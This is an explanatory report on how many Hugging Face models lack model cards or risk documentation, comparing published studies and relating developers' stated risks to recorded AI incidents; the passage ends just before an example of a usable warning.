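# Missing documentation on Hugging Face models and the growth of open multimodal models

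## What is a model card, and who is expected to write one?

A model card is a document that tells potential users what an AI model is for, what data its developers trained it on, how it did in tests, and where it fails. The main place to find model cards is the Hub, a public website run by the company Hugging Face where people store, find and download AI models. Hugging Face expects whoever uploads a model to write its card but doesn't require it, and many uploaders don't write one.

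### The Hub

The Hub has been the main global platform for sharing downloadable models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of its download history by Longpre and colleagues (2025). The first million models took more than 1,000 days from March 2022, when tracking began, but the second million took only 335, according to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025). Hugging Face's own list, *Models*, showed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026. The Hub also holds about a million datasets and 1.5 million "Spaces" (small applications that run in a browser), according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users for 2025.

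The Hub may soon have a new owner. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would stay open and that developers would not need Nvidia hardware to use it, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*.

Each model on the Hub has a repository, which is a set of files with its own web page. The biggest files hold the weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers the model learned in training. A configuration file usually records the model's architecture, and a text file named README.md holds the model card. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises developers to use separate repositories for different sets of weights. A company that releases one model in five sizes will therefore normally add five repositories,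 so the Hub's total of three million overstates the number of independently developed models.

Users can filter the list of models by task, size, language, licence, or the program that will run them. Each entry shows the model's owner, task, number of parameters, date of last change, and counts of downloads and likes. The download count covers only the previous 30 days, as Friedman notes in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. Clicking an entry opens the model's page, where the card takes up most of the space. Some developers "gate" their models, requiring users to log in and agree to share their contact details before downloading them.

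Programmers can also download a model without visiting its page, by putting the model's name in a line of code. Those who work this way may never see the card.

### What goes in a card, and what the Hub requires

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to publish test results separately for different groups of people and different conditions, because a good average can hide bad results for one group. They also wanted developers to state what the model was and was not for. Mitchell later joined Hugging Face. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the model card there as a text file with a header of metadata.

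The text is free-form. Hugging Face supplies a template, with headings for:

- model details, including who made the model and under what licence
- uses: direct, downstream and out of scope
- bias, risks and limitations
- how to get started with the model
- training details
- evaluation
- environmental impact

Several optional headings follow, including technical specifications, a glossary and the names of the card's authors. If the uploader leaves a field empty, the template fills it with the placeholder "[More Information Needed]".

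The header lists facts such as the licence, languages, training datasets and task in a fixed, machine-readable format, which the site uses for its search filters. Very little of it concerns risk. Among the fields that Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes, the closest to a warning is the tag "not-for-all-audiences", which puts a notice in front of the page that visitors can click through. Any other information about how a model might fail or do harm has to go in the free text, which the filters don't cover.

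Model cards and their contents are voluntary, including the licence. Hugging Face's documentation lists what a card "should describe", including limitations, biases and ethical considerations, but sets no penalty for leaving them out. The company's course for developers, *Building a model card*, says that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models" and that those who write one need not include every section. When Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, they found a card of some kind for 498, but an explicit licence for only 425. Cards are much rarer across the Hub as a whole.

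Software fills some of the gaps, which makes a page look better documented than it is. For models built with Transformers, Hugging Face's code library, the Hub infers the task from the configuration file. Many other libraries write a header automatically at upload. A repository can therefore have a README file, a task label and a row of tags even if nobody has written a sentence about the model. A survey that counts README files will find more model cards than one that looks for descriptions. The release checklist now also suggests that developers let a coding agent, an AI system that does programming tasks, handle both the upload and the card.

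Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* lists developers, students, policymakers, ethicists and people affected by a model as readers of model cards, and acknowledges that it is difficult to serve them all with one document. For example, a developer may want to know how much memory the model needs, while a policymaker may want to know who tested it and for what.

### Open weights and open source

Nearly everything on the Hub is called "open", but the word has different meanings. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the developer also releases the data and code used to build it. An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and sufficient information about its training data.

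Most well-known open models are only open-weight. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source. Some developers release more than weights. For example, Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, also publishes its training data. People often use "open source" for open-weight models too, and Hugging Face itself calls its seasonal surveys of the Hub "State of Open Source".

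Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run, test and alter it, but can learn almost nothing about its training data by reading the billions of numbers in the file. If the developer has not described that data in the model card or a linked paper, an outsider has no reliable way to find out what it was.

### Base models and derivatives

A base model is the model from which someone made another, and the result is a derivative model. The Hub recognises four ways of making one:

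- A **fine-tune** is a base model that someone has trained further on new examples.
- An **adapter** is a small file of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour when a program loads the two together.
- A **quantized** model stores each weight less precisely, so that the files shrink and the model runs on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality.
- A **merge** combines the weights of two or more models.

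Suppose a company releases a model with 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 54 gigabytes, too much for a home graphics card. A volunteer rounds them to 4 bits, which brings the total to about 14 gigabytes, and uploads the compressed copy. A hobbyist then trains the volunteer's copy on horror stories and uploads that too. The Hub now lists three repositories with three owners, each of whom is supposed to write a card. The hobbyist's header might look like this:

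```
---
license: apache-2.0
language: en
pipeline_tag: text-generation
base_model: volunteer/company-27b-4bit
base_model_relation: finetune
---
```

The header leads a reader back to the volunteer's copy. Tracing the model from there to the company depends on whether the volunteer filled in the same field. If the company ran safety tests, it ran them on its own weights. Compression can change how a model behaves, so theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* advises businesses to test quantized versions separately. Further training can change a model's behavior much more.

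Derivatives make up a large part of what people download. In the late-October list, a text model named flint had 14,000 downloads on its developer's page, while a compressed copy by Unsloth, a community account that specialises in such conversions, had 178,000. Some derivatives are made to remove a safeguard. Of the thirty models at the top of the trending list that day, four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, terms people use to advertise that they have removed a model's tendency to refuse requests. For those four, the original developer's description of how the model handles harmful requests would be wrong.

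Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the most derivatives. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report counted 151,448 derivative repositories, with roughly 180 to 210 more arriving each day, in a passage quoted by Constellation Research. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's own figure that August was more than 300,000. The gap may be partly due to different definitions of a derivative. In March, Hugging Face had counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 models when it included everything tagged Qwen. Alibaba wrote few of the model cards for these derivatives. Qwen's own team published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, according to a summary of the summer report in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

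### Multimodal models

A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text with images, sound or video. The Hub sorts models by task tag, a label for a model's inputs and outputs.

| Task tag | Takes in | Produces | Example from the October 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| image-text-to-text | images and text | text | Qwen3.8-27B |
| text-to-image | text | images | MOSS-Image-SFT |
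| image-to-video | an image, often with text | video | LTX-2.5 |
| text-to-speech | text | speech | drama-3 |
| any-to-any | several kinds | several kinds | none in the top thirty |

The important distinction is between models that only read images and models that generate images, sound or video. Qwen3.8-27B can describe a photograph or answer questions about a chart, but it outputs only text, so its card should cover how often it misreads images. LTX-2.5 generates video, so its card should cover what and whom it can depict. A single total for the fast-growing category of multimodal models combines both kinds.

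Task tags can also be unreliable. In October, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, carried the image-text-to-text tag, but a popular compressed copy of it was tagged for plain text generation. The copy may have left out the part that handles images, or its tag may have been wrong. Other entries had no task tag, so a count of multimodal models by tag will miss some.

### Counting repositories and counting downloads

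Downloads from the Hub are concentrated in a small share of repositories. theCUBE Research reports that by the summer of 2026, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. The Hub had 2.96 million public models at the time, so those shares correspond to about 44,000 repositories and about 2.5 million models.

Hugging Face's March report found that only about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads. New uploads cannot explain the difference. The Hub grew from 2.43 to 2.96 million models between January and the summer, and if all the new models had stayed below 200 downloads, the share would have reached about 59%. The two reports probably counted differently, but both show that many models get few downloads. The March report also found that the top 200 models, 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

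Few of the most downloaded models are famous. Only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked in 2026, and no model released that year reached the top 25 by downloads. The AI Wire gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so a search engine can compare them. It was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months and has 5,156 likes.

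A figure like 1.55 billion downloads is not a count of people, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. Hugging Face acknowledges that this inflates the numbers for small models. Longpre and colleagues used a stricter count than the Hub's and found 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models over five years. Download counts also miss people who use an open model through a paid online service, since the provider may download the files once and serve thousands of customers.

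Whether documentation looks common or rare can depend on whether one counts repositories or downloads. If the most downloaded 1.5% of repositories all had excellent cards and the rest had none, 98.5% of models would be undocumented, yet 99.2% of downloads would come with an excellent card. The first figure describes what a person would find by opening models at random, while the second describes what accompanies a typical download.

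Both units are needed. The download-weighted share better reflects everyday exposure, but the remaining 0.8% still amounts to at least 12 million downloads, since all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone had 1.55 billion. Also, a model built to do harm can matter even if very few people use it.

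## How many models lack a model card or any account of their risks?

About a third of the models on the Hub had no model card in 2025, according to the latest counts of the whole site. Many more have a card that leaves out their risks. In the summer of 2024, when the Hub held more than 700,000 models, two research teams using different methods each found about 10,000 with a description of risks. Popular models are more likely to have one, but published figures range from about 1% to 75%, depending on what researchers count as a description of risks.

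### Models without a card

The first counts date from 2022, when the Hub had less than a fortieth of the models it has now. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) collected the cards of all 55,280 models on the site on 4 July. After they discarded empty files, 21,902 cards remained, so 60.38% of models had none. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found cards in 32,111 of the 74,970 repositories on the site on 1 October, which is 42.8%, although their text says 44.2%. Models with a card accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

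Over the next two years the Hub grew tenfold and cards became more common. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) found cards in 60.2% of repositories in July 2024. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) found that over 31% of models had no card in March 2025. A few months later *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reported 1,247,149 cards, covering 67.04% of models.

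The share of models without a card therefore fell from about 60% to about 33% in three years. The number of models without one still rose, from about 33,000 to about 610,000, because the Hub was growing so fast. If a third of models still lack a card, that is just over a million of the 3.19 million on the site in October 2026.

The shortest model card in the *Anatomy* dataset had 11 characters, and half had fewer than about 238 words. Lang Oreamuno's team read a random sample of 378 cards from 2022 and sorted their sections by hand. Of these cards, 93.7% had a heading for details about the model, 57.7% had one for training data and 52.4% had one for intended use. The team put the share of sections with no text at 31% for intended use and 30.2% for training data. Only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations.

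### The July 2024 snapshot

Researchers have mostly used keyword searches to find out how many cards cover risks. Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect each standard section and found a limitations section in 17.4% of cards. Fewer than half of repositories had a card, so only about 7.5% of repositories had a limitations section. The rate was higher for popular models, at 22.1% for the 1,000 most downloaded and 39% for the top 100.

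Rao and colleagues also checked whether the sections contained anything. They downloaded a snapshot of the Hub in July 2024 and searched every card for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility or safety. They then set aside sections with no real content and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, list the individual risks in the rest. Its answers matched those of human readers on 90% of a sample of 50 cards. Finally, where several cards had the same risk text, they kept only the most downloaded one.

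| What remained at each step | Number | Share of cards | Share of repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 765,973 | | 100% |
| Repositories with a card | 461,181 | 100% | 60.2% |
| Cards with a risk section | 64,116 | 13.9% | 8.4% |
| Cards whose risk section had content | 9,668 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Cards left after removing repeated texts | 2,672 | 0.58% | 0.35% |

The team found that 54,448 of the 64,116 apparent risk sections had no content of their own. In 52,983 of those, the uploader had kept Hugging Face's template with its placeholder text. Most of the other 1,465 referred the reader to another model's card, which can be useful, for example when a compressed copy points to the original. But counting all 1,465 as documentation would raise the share of repositories with an account of risks only from 1.3% to 1.5%.

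With repeated texts removed, the last row shows how many different accounts of risk people had written. It understates how many models had a risk section, because a model still has one if its text also appears elsewhere. A repository chosen at random in July 2024 had a 1.3% chance of having a risk section with content, not 0.35%.

The widely quoted claim that 86% of model cards mention no risks also comes from this snapshot. It appears in a figure caption in *RiskRAG* (2025), a paper by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues about a tool that drafts risk reports. The 86% is all the cards except the 14% that have a risk section.

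The 86% figure understates the gap in two ways. It excludes repositories that have no card, and with those included, 91.6% had no risk section. It also counts the 52,983 cards with only template text as mentioning risks. If template text and references to other cards don't count, 97.9% of cards and 98.7% of repositories had no account of risks.

*RiskRAG* also reports that 96% of the cards with risk sections copied them from a small set of other cards. This overstates how common copying was, because most of the duplicates were the blank template. Among the 9,668 cards with content, about 7,000 (72%) repeated a text that the team had already kept from another card.

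### A second count from the same summer

*Responsible AI in the OSS*, by a different team (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues), arrived at nearly the same number. The team started from the 700,072 repositories on the Hub on 15 June 2024 and left out gated repositories whose files they could not inspect. They kept only models that looked ready to use, meaning those with at least one of several signs, such as a task tag, a button offering sample code, or compatibility with Hugging Face's paid hosting. This left 456,545 models.

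The team found documented risks for 2.2% of the 456,545 models, counting models without a card as undocumented. They looked for risk sections with a scanner that Hugging Face's ethics staff had built to check which parts of a card an uploader had filled in. Before scanning, they deleted placeholder phrases that software libraries insert, such as the statement that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model". That statement is the same for every model, but it would pass a keyword search for "risks", "biases" or "limitations".

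More models reported test results (15.9%) than documented risks, and fewer reported the carbon emissions from training (0.7%). Only about 0.1% covered all three subjects. In a small group of 7,092 models with released training data and a known size, a higher share (7.86%) documented risks.

The 2.2% is higher than the 1.3% from Rao's team mainly because Chakraborti and colleagues excluded over 240,000 repositories before dividing. If they had divided by all 700,072, they would have got about 1.4%. Their 2.2% of 456,545 is about 10,000 models, very close to the 9,668 in the July snapshot.

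The two teams used different software and different exclusion rules, so their agreement is good evidence that the true number in mid-2024 was around 10,000. Both teams counted warnings whether or not they were adequate, so a single vague sentence could be enough.

### The 500 most-downloaded models

The studies from 2026 cover only the more popular models. Chae and colleagues found a card for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January. They searched those cards for safety-related keywords from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology risk framework and reported "safety-specific fields" in 376 of the 500 models (75.2%).

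That is far higher than any other published figure, and the keyword list probably explains much of the difference. The list includes any word beginning with "capabilit" or "environment", as well as "availability", "synthetic" and "exposure". The "capabilit" keyword belongs to the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a card that mentioned a model's "coding capabilities" would count as covering those weapons. This may be why 256 of the 500 models matched that category, compared with 183 for harmful bias.

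The 75.2% figure is therefore best read as a loose upper limit on the share of top models whose cards discuss safety. The bias category, with 183 models (36.6%), may better indicate how many mention a recognisable risk, because keywords such as "bias" and "discriminat" are more specific. But these are still keyword matches, and a card can discuss other risks without mentioning bias.

The same study found acceptable use policies, in which developers list the uses they forbid, for 106 models (21.2%). That total excludes Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models because neither their cards nor their licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including the policy would raise the share to about 40%. Excluding it seems reasonable for a study of documentation, since someone reading a Qwen card would not learn that the policy existed.

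Chae's team also tested whether more popular models had more thorough documentation. They compared each model's downloads with the number of governance-related keywords in its documentation, and found that downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² < 0.01). The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while Qwen's contained few.

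This result covers only 500 very popular models, so it can't show that popularity is unrelated to documentation across the Hub. Other evidence suggests the two are related. In 2022, limitations sections were more than twice as common in the top 100 cards as in all cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study that graded cards from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher than the bottom 1,000. A model with a million downloads is likely to have a better card than one with ten, but download counts don't help much in predicting card quality among the most popular models.

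### Models with more than 100 downloads

In a much larger study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records for 2,942,466 models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then used a tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit, to produce an AI bill of materials for each of these models, which is a machine-readable list of the model's parts, sources, licence and known limits. The tool fills in its fields from the model card, the metadata and the other files in the repository.

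The tool found technical limitations for 16.74% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%. It found licences (73.14%) and training datasets (39.35%) more often, perhaps because both have fields in the card's machine-readable header. 13.50% of the models had a link to a research paper.

Erfan and colleagues also broke down their results by task. Adding up their subgroups gives these rates for the three task tags with the most models among those they listed:

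| Task tag | Models | Limitations field | Safety-risk field |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-generation | 82,591 | 15.8% | 9.4% |
| image-text-to-text | 3,090 | 20.2% | 21.4% |
| text-to-image | 1,648 | 11.0% | 7.3% |

Models that read images and answer in text had a safety-risk field about three times as often as models that generate images. Image generators had the lowest rates in the table, even though they can produce fake photographs of real people. The text-generation row may include some models that belong in other rows. The tool recorded a purpose for almost every model, although many repositories have no task tag, so it may have used text generation as a default.

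Other results from this study look like failures of the tool. Seven fields for information from the model card, including intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics, were empty for all 97,940 models. But about half the cards in the hand-sorted sample from 2022 had a heading for intended use, and Chakraborti's team found test results for 15.9% of deployable models. It is much more likely that the tool didn't recognise the information, or searched in the wrong place, than that nobody had supplied it.

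The figure for descriptions has a similar problem. Nearly every bill of materials had a description field, but only 211 (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text. Such a low share among the Hub's popular models does not fit with the *Anatomy* dataset, where the typical card is over 200 words long. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

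The counts for limitations and safety risks are more believable, because the tool found those fields for thousands of models. But they could be too high or too low, because the tool may have missed warnings under unusual headings or accepted template text as a real warning. According to the study, a filled field can still be vague or out of date.

### Why the figures differ

The table below puts the main counts together.

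| Date | Study | Models or cards examined | Result | How the researchers detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | all 55,280 models | 60.4% had no card | looked for a card that was not empty |
| October 2022 | Liang and colleagues | all 74,970 models | 57.2% had no card | looked for a README file |
| October 2022 | Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards | 17.4% had a limitations section | keywords |
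| June 2024 | Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 deployable models | 2.2% documented risks | section scanner, after deleting placeholder text |
| July 2024 | Rao and colleagues | all 765,973 models | 39.8% had no card | looked for a card |
| July 2024 | Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards | 13.9% had a risk section | keywords |
| July 2024 | Rao and colleagues | all 765,973 models | 1.3% had a risk section with content | keywords, then a check of the content |
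| March 2025 | *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* | all models | over 31% had no card | looked for a card |
| 2025 | *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* | about 1.86 million models | 33.0% had no card | looked for a card |
| January 2026 | Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models | 0.4% had no card; 75.2% had safety-related fields; 21.2% had an acceptable use policy | keywords for safety |
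| 2026 | Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | 16.7% had a limitations field; 9.8% had a safety-risk field | automatic extraction |

The estimates differ mostly because of three choices: what to divide by, which models to include and what to accept as documentation. The July 2024 snapshot shows the effects of changing the denominator and the standard for documentation while everything else stays the same. Its 64,116 risk sections appear in 13.9% of cards but 8.4% of repositories. Counting only sections with content lowers the share of repositories from 8.4% to 1.3%.

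The effect of popularity is easiest to see in details that are simple to detect, such as licences. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 159,000 models, which found a licence for 32% of them. The share was 73% among models with more than 100 downloads and 85% among the top 500. The figures come from studies from different years, so popularity may not explain the whole difference, but it probably explains a good part of it.

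That analysis of 159,000 models also found bias information for 18% of them. This is much higher than the 2.2% from Chakraborti's team, but the two studies used different samples and measures, and any mention of bias is easier to find than a completed section on risks.

Small samples can give an even more favourable impression. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% included evaluation metrics, though several subjects important for transparency were each covered by fewer than half. In 2022, only 15.4% of all cards had an evaluation section. The 100 cards were probably much better than average, so their rates can't be generalised to the whole Hub.

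The gap between the two 2026 studies is harder to explain. Chae and colleagues examined models that were more popular than those in Erfan and colleagues' study, and they used a much looser test. Both choices would raise the result, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell how much each one contributed. Running both tests on the same 500 models would separate the two effects.

The best estimate of the chance that a randomly picked model has a card is the 67% from 2025. The best estimate of the chance that it has a description of risks is the 1.3% from July 2024, or 2.2% if models that aren't ready to use are excluded. Among models with at least a modest following, the share with a description of risks is probably closer to the 10% to 17% that Erfan and colleagues found, with a wide margin for the tool's errors.

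None of these studies measured what share of downloads comes with a description of risks. The closest figure is that models with a card accounted for 90.5% of downloads in 2022, but this includes cards that don't describe risks. The top 500 models also give some indication, because the 200 most popular account for about half of all downloads. Nearly all of the 500 have a card, and between a third and three quarters of them mention a risk, depending on which keywords are counted.

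### Has documentation improved?

Model cards have become more common, according to all five counts from 2022 to 2025. Such counts are hard to get badly wrong because a repository either has a README file or doesn't. Some of the increase comes from software that creates a card automatically.

Rao's team made the only direct comparison of risk sections over time by also running their search on the October 2022 cards. They found risk sections in 17.3% of those cards, compared with 13.9% in 2024, and concluded that the situation may have got worse. But the share of all repositories with a risk section rose slightly, from 7.4% to 8.4%, because a larger share of repositories had a card by 2024.

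The paper also gives two counts of the 2022 cards with a risk section, 5,546 in one place and 4,546 in another. With the lower count, the 2022 share would be 14.2% and the decline would almost disappear. The higher count is more likely correct, because it fits the 17.4% that Liang and colleagues found in the same cards.

The change in content is much larger, whichever number is right. In 2022 only 367 of the risk sections lacked any information about risks, but by 2024, 54,448 did. The share of cards with a real account of risks therefore fell from at least 13% to 2.1%, and the share of repositories with such a card fell from at least 5.6% to 1.3%. The number of these cards roughly doubled, while the number of repositories grew tenfold.

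Most of the gap between the 17.4% from Liang and colleagues and the 2.2% from Chakraborti and colleagues seems to reflect the many models uploaded between 2022 and 2024 with a blank template or no card. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute their lower figure to the removal of placeholder text. Removing it made a large difference in 2024, but it would have changed the 2022 figure little because there were few placeholders then.

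Even so, the 2022 figure may be inflated. The cards with risk information that year contained only 322 distinct texts, each used on at least a dozen cards on average. A few families of mass-produced models with the same short warning could have raised the rate considerably. If each distinct text is counted only once, the decline is much smaller, from 0.43% of repositories to 0.35%.

It is not known whether documentation has improved since July 2024. The 2026 studies can't be compared with the earlier ones because they used different tests and looked only at popular models. Erfan and colleagues left out the 2.84 million models with 100 downloads or fewer, which make up 97% of models on the Hub. Repeating the 2024 search on a current snapshot, with the same rule for placeholder text, would give a comparable figure.

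## How useful are the risk sections that do exist?

Most risk sections on the Hub give readers little they can act on. Developers write mainly about bias and errors, often in words that would fit almost any model. They rarely mention fraud, which is among the most frequently recorded harms from AI, and few developers explain how to reduce the risks they name.

### How Rao and colleagues sorted the risks

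The fullest evidence comes from the July 2024 snapshot, in which Rao and colleagues found 37,401 mentions of a risk across the 9,668 cards whose risk sections had content. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each mention as a short phrase beginning with a verb, such as "Underperforms on non-English languages". They then merged duplicates, first with software and then by hand, and published the resulting 2,863 distinct risks as the AI Model Risk Catalog.

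GPT-4o also sorted the risks into seven categories devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It classified each risk three times, and the team kept a category only if it came up at least twice. They checked the results in three ways:

- GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 50 risks.
- It agreed on 83% of the risks in an MIT collection that people had already labelled.
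- When the team read through the whole catalogue, they judged fewer than 1% of the labels to be wrong.

The third result is hard to reconcile with the other two. The reviewers could see GPT-4o's answer, which may have made them more likely to accept it, and many risks fit more than one category. It is safer to assume that about one label in six is debatable. That wouldn't change which categories are largest, but it could affect the small ones.

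### Which risks developers mention

Bias and toxic content make up 44% of the risks that developers name. This consists of unfair discrimination (24%), toxic content (12%) and unequal performance for different groups (8%). The paper also gives toxic content as 8% in one place, but the parts add up to 44% only if it is 12%.

Another 37% concern system failures and limitations, nearly all of which involve a lack of capability or robustness. These entries are often the most specific. For example, some developers warn about "texts longer than 128 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word) or compression flaws in JPEG images.

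Developers mention false information less often (10%), followed by malicious use (4%) and privacy and security (3%). Social, economic and environmental harms account for less than 2%. The rarest category, at 0.6%, covers people relying too much on AI or losing control over their decisions.

The paper gives the same main figures for the 2,863 distinct risks and for all 37,401 mentions, so it is unclear which these percentages describe. The difference could matter, because a warning copied onto a thousand cards would count once among the distinct risks but a thousand times among the mentions.

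Between October 2022 and July 2024, bias and toxicity overtook system failures as the largest category. The share for false information fell by two thirds, while malicious use rose fourfold and privacy and security sixfold, both from a low starting point. The 2022 catalogue had only 474 distinct risks, so if the shares were calculated from those, malicious use began with about five entries.

Rao and colleagues link both increases to the growth of multimodal models. Models with multimodal input account for about 2% of the catalogue's risks, but 14% of those about malicious use. The average length of risk sections also fell from 883 characters to 760.

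### Comparison with researchers' lists and recorded harms

The team compared the risks developers described with two other collections. The MIT AI Risk Repository listed 967 risks at the time, drawn from 43 frameworks written mostly by academics. The AI Incident Database collects reports of actual harm, mainly from the press, and held 869 incidents in January 2025.

| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
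|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxicity, plus system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| False information | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The first row combines two categories, and its figure for researchers is what remains after subtracting the others. Developers' concerns are relevant but narrow. The two subjects they write about most account for about half of recorded harms, with bias and toxicity making up 27% of incidents and system failures 24%.

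The gap between the risks described in model cards and those seen in incidents is widest for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents, and disinformation and surveillance made up another 7%.

The gap between researchers and incidents is less certain, because people labelled the researchers' risks and GPT-4o labelled the incidents. In the test on MIT's collection, GPT-4o wrongly put 32 risks under malicious use, more than in any other category. That is 3% of the collection, so different labelling could explain part of the gap between 17% and 22%. It can't explain the gap between developers and incidents, because GPT-4o labelled both.

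### Does press coverage explain the mismatch?

The incident database may reflect what journalists choose to report. If so, developers could be right about the risks where the two disagree.

The premise is sound. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the database as neither complete nor representative, because it relies on media reports, almost all of them in English, and the media favour surprising or controversial events. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps before an incident enters a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as relevant. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user is likely to pass every step, but a credit-scoring model may penalise people in certain postcodes without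 anyone ever noticing.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) says that databases built around single events tend to miss harms that accumulate over time. The database therefore probably undercounts slow, diffuse discrimination, and developers' emphasis on bias may be more justified than the 27% figure suggests.

Fraud may be overcounted for the opposite reason. In a spring roundup, the editors of the AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledged that deepfake scams are prominent among the incidents they add because they are prominent in the press. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that impersonation for profit was the largest and most repetitive theme among 108 entries added over the previous winter.

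The share of malicious use also depends on when and how people count. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, a later classification of the same database, put the share at 35% overall and 57% for incidents from 2025. Fraud, scams and manipulation accounted for 329 of the 426 malicious-use incidents. But a different language model classified the incidents, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a comparison with human reviewers on only 10 incidents.

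Even an accurate count of entries would not measure the amount of harm, because some entries cover many people. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

If press bias explained the gap, malicious use would make up 4% of real harms but 22% of recorded ones, so such incidents would have to be about seven times as likely to enter the database as other harms. That is conceivable when the other harms are slow and diffuse, but harder to believe when they are car crashes or chatbot failures, which also attract reporters.

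The two collections cover different things, which is a better defence of developers. The incident database includes a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and a Google image search for chief executives that showed mostly men. Neither has much to do with a typical model on the Hub. Similarly, the developer of a model that sorts product reviews has good reason not to mention deepfakes.

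The comparison therefore can't show whether any particular card is wrong, or what share of cards should mention fraud. Finding out would require checking the cards of models that could plausibly be used for fraud, such as those that clone voices or generate faces. For these models the exact share of incidents hardly matters, because the database shows that people use such tools to commit fraud. MIT attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voice or images. Yet in the study of models with more than 100 downloads, image generators had a safety-risk field less often than models that only read images.

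### Why developers rarely mention fraud

This is partly because fraud is hard to test for. A developer can measure a model's errors before release, but fraud depends on what someone else later does with the model. Rao and colleagues suggest that this makes such harms hard for researchers to foresee and even harder for developers.

Developers who notice a danger may describe only the ability that creates it. One text-to-video model in the catalogue has "outputs realistic faces" listed as a risk. Those faces could appear in an investment scam, a fake dating profile or a political hoax, and each would need different precautions. A researcher's entry on the same subject in the MIT collection at least explains that people already use synthetic identities maliciously.

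Developers may also have little incentive to write about harm to others. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this by comparing 1,901 AI incidents with a different kind of document, the risk disclosures that US-listed companies must make to investors. For 42% of fraud incidents and 33% of system failures, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. The team's explanation is that fraud hurts its victims and rarely the company, partly because the law largely shields online platforms from liability for what others post.

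This evidence is only suggestive. Companies failed to disclose 50% of harms across all types, so they disclosed fraud more often than average. The study also didn't measure what incidents cost the companies. But if listed companies with a legal duty to disclose leave out many harms to third parties, volunteers on the Hub have even less reason to include them.

### Vague and usable warnings

Many entries in the catalogue describe risks too generally to be useful, such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion". Chae and colleagues make the same complaint about popular models, whose developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without saying how they tested the model, how it failed or what made it less safe.

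Here is an invented example of a vague warning:

> This model may generate harmful or misleading content. Users should exercise caution.

And here is an invented example of a usable one:

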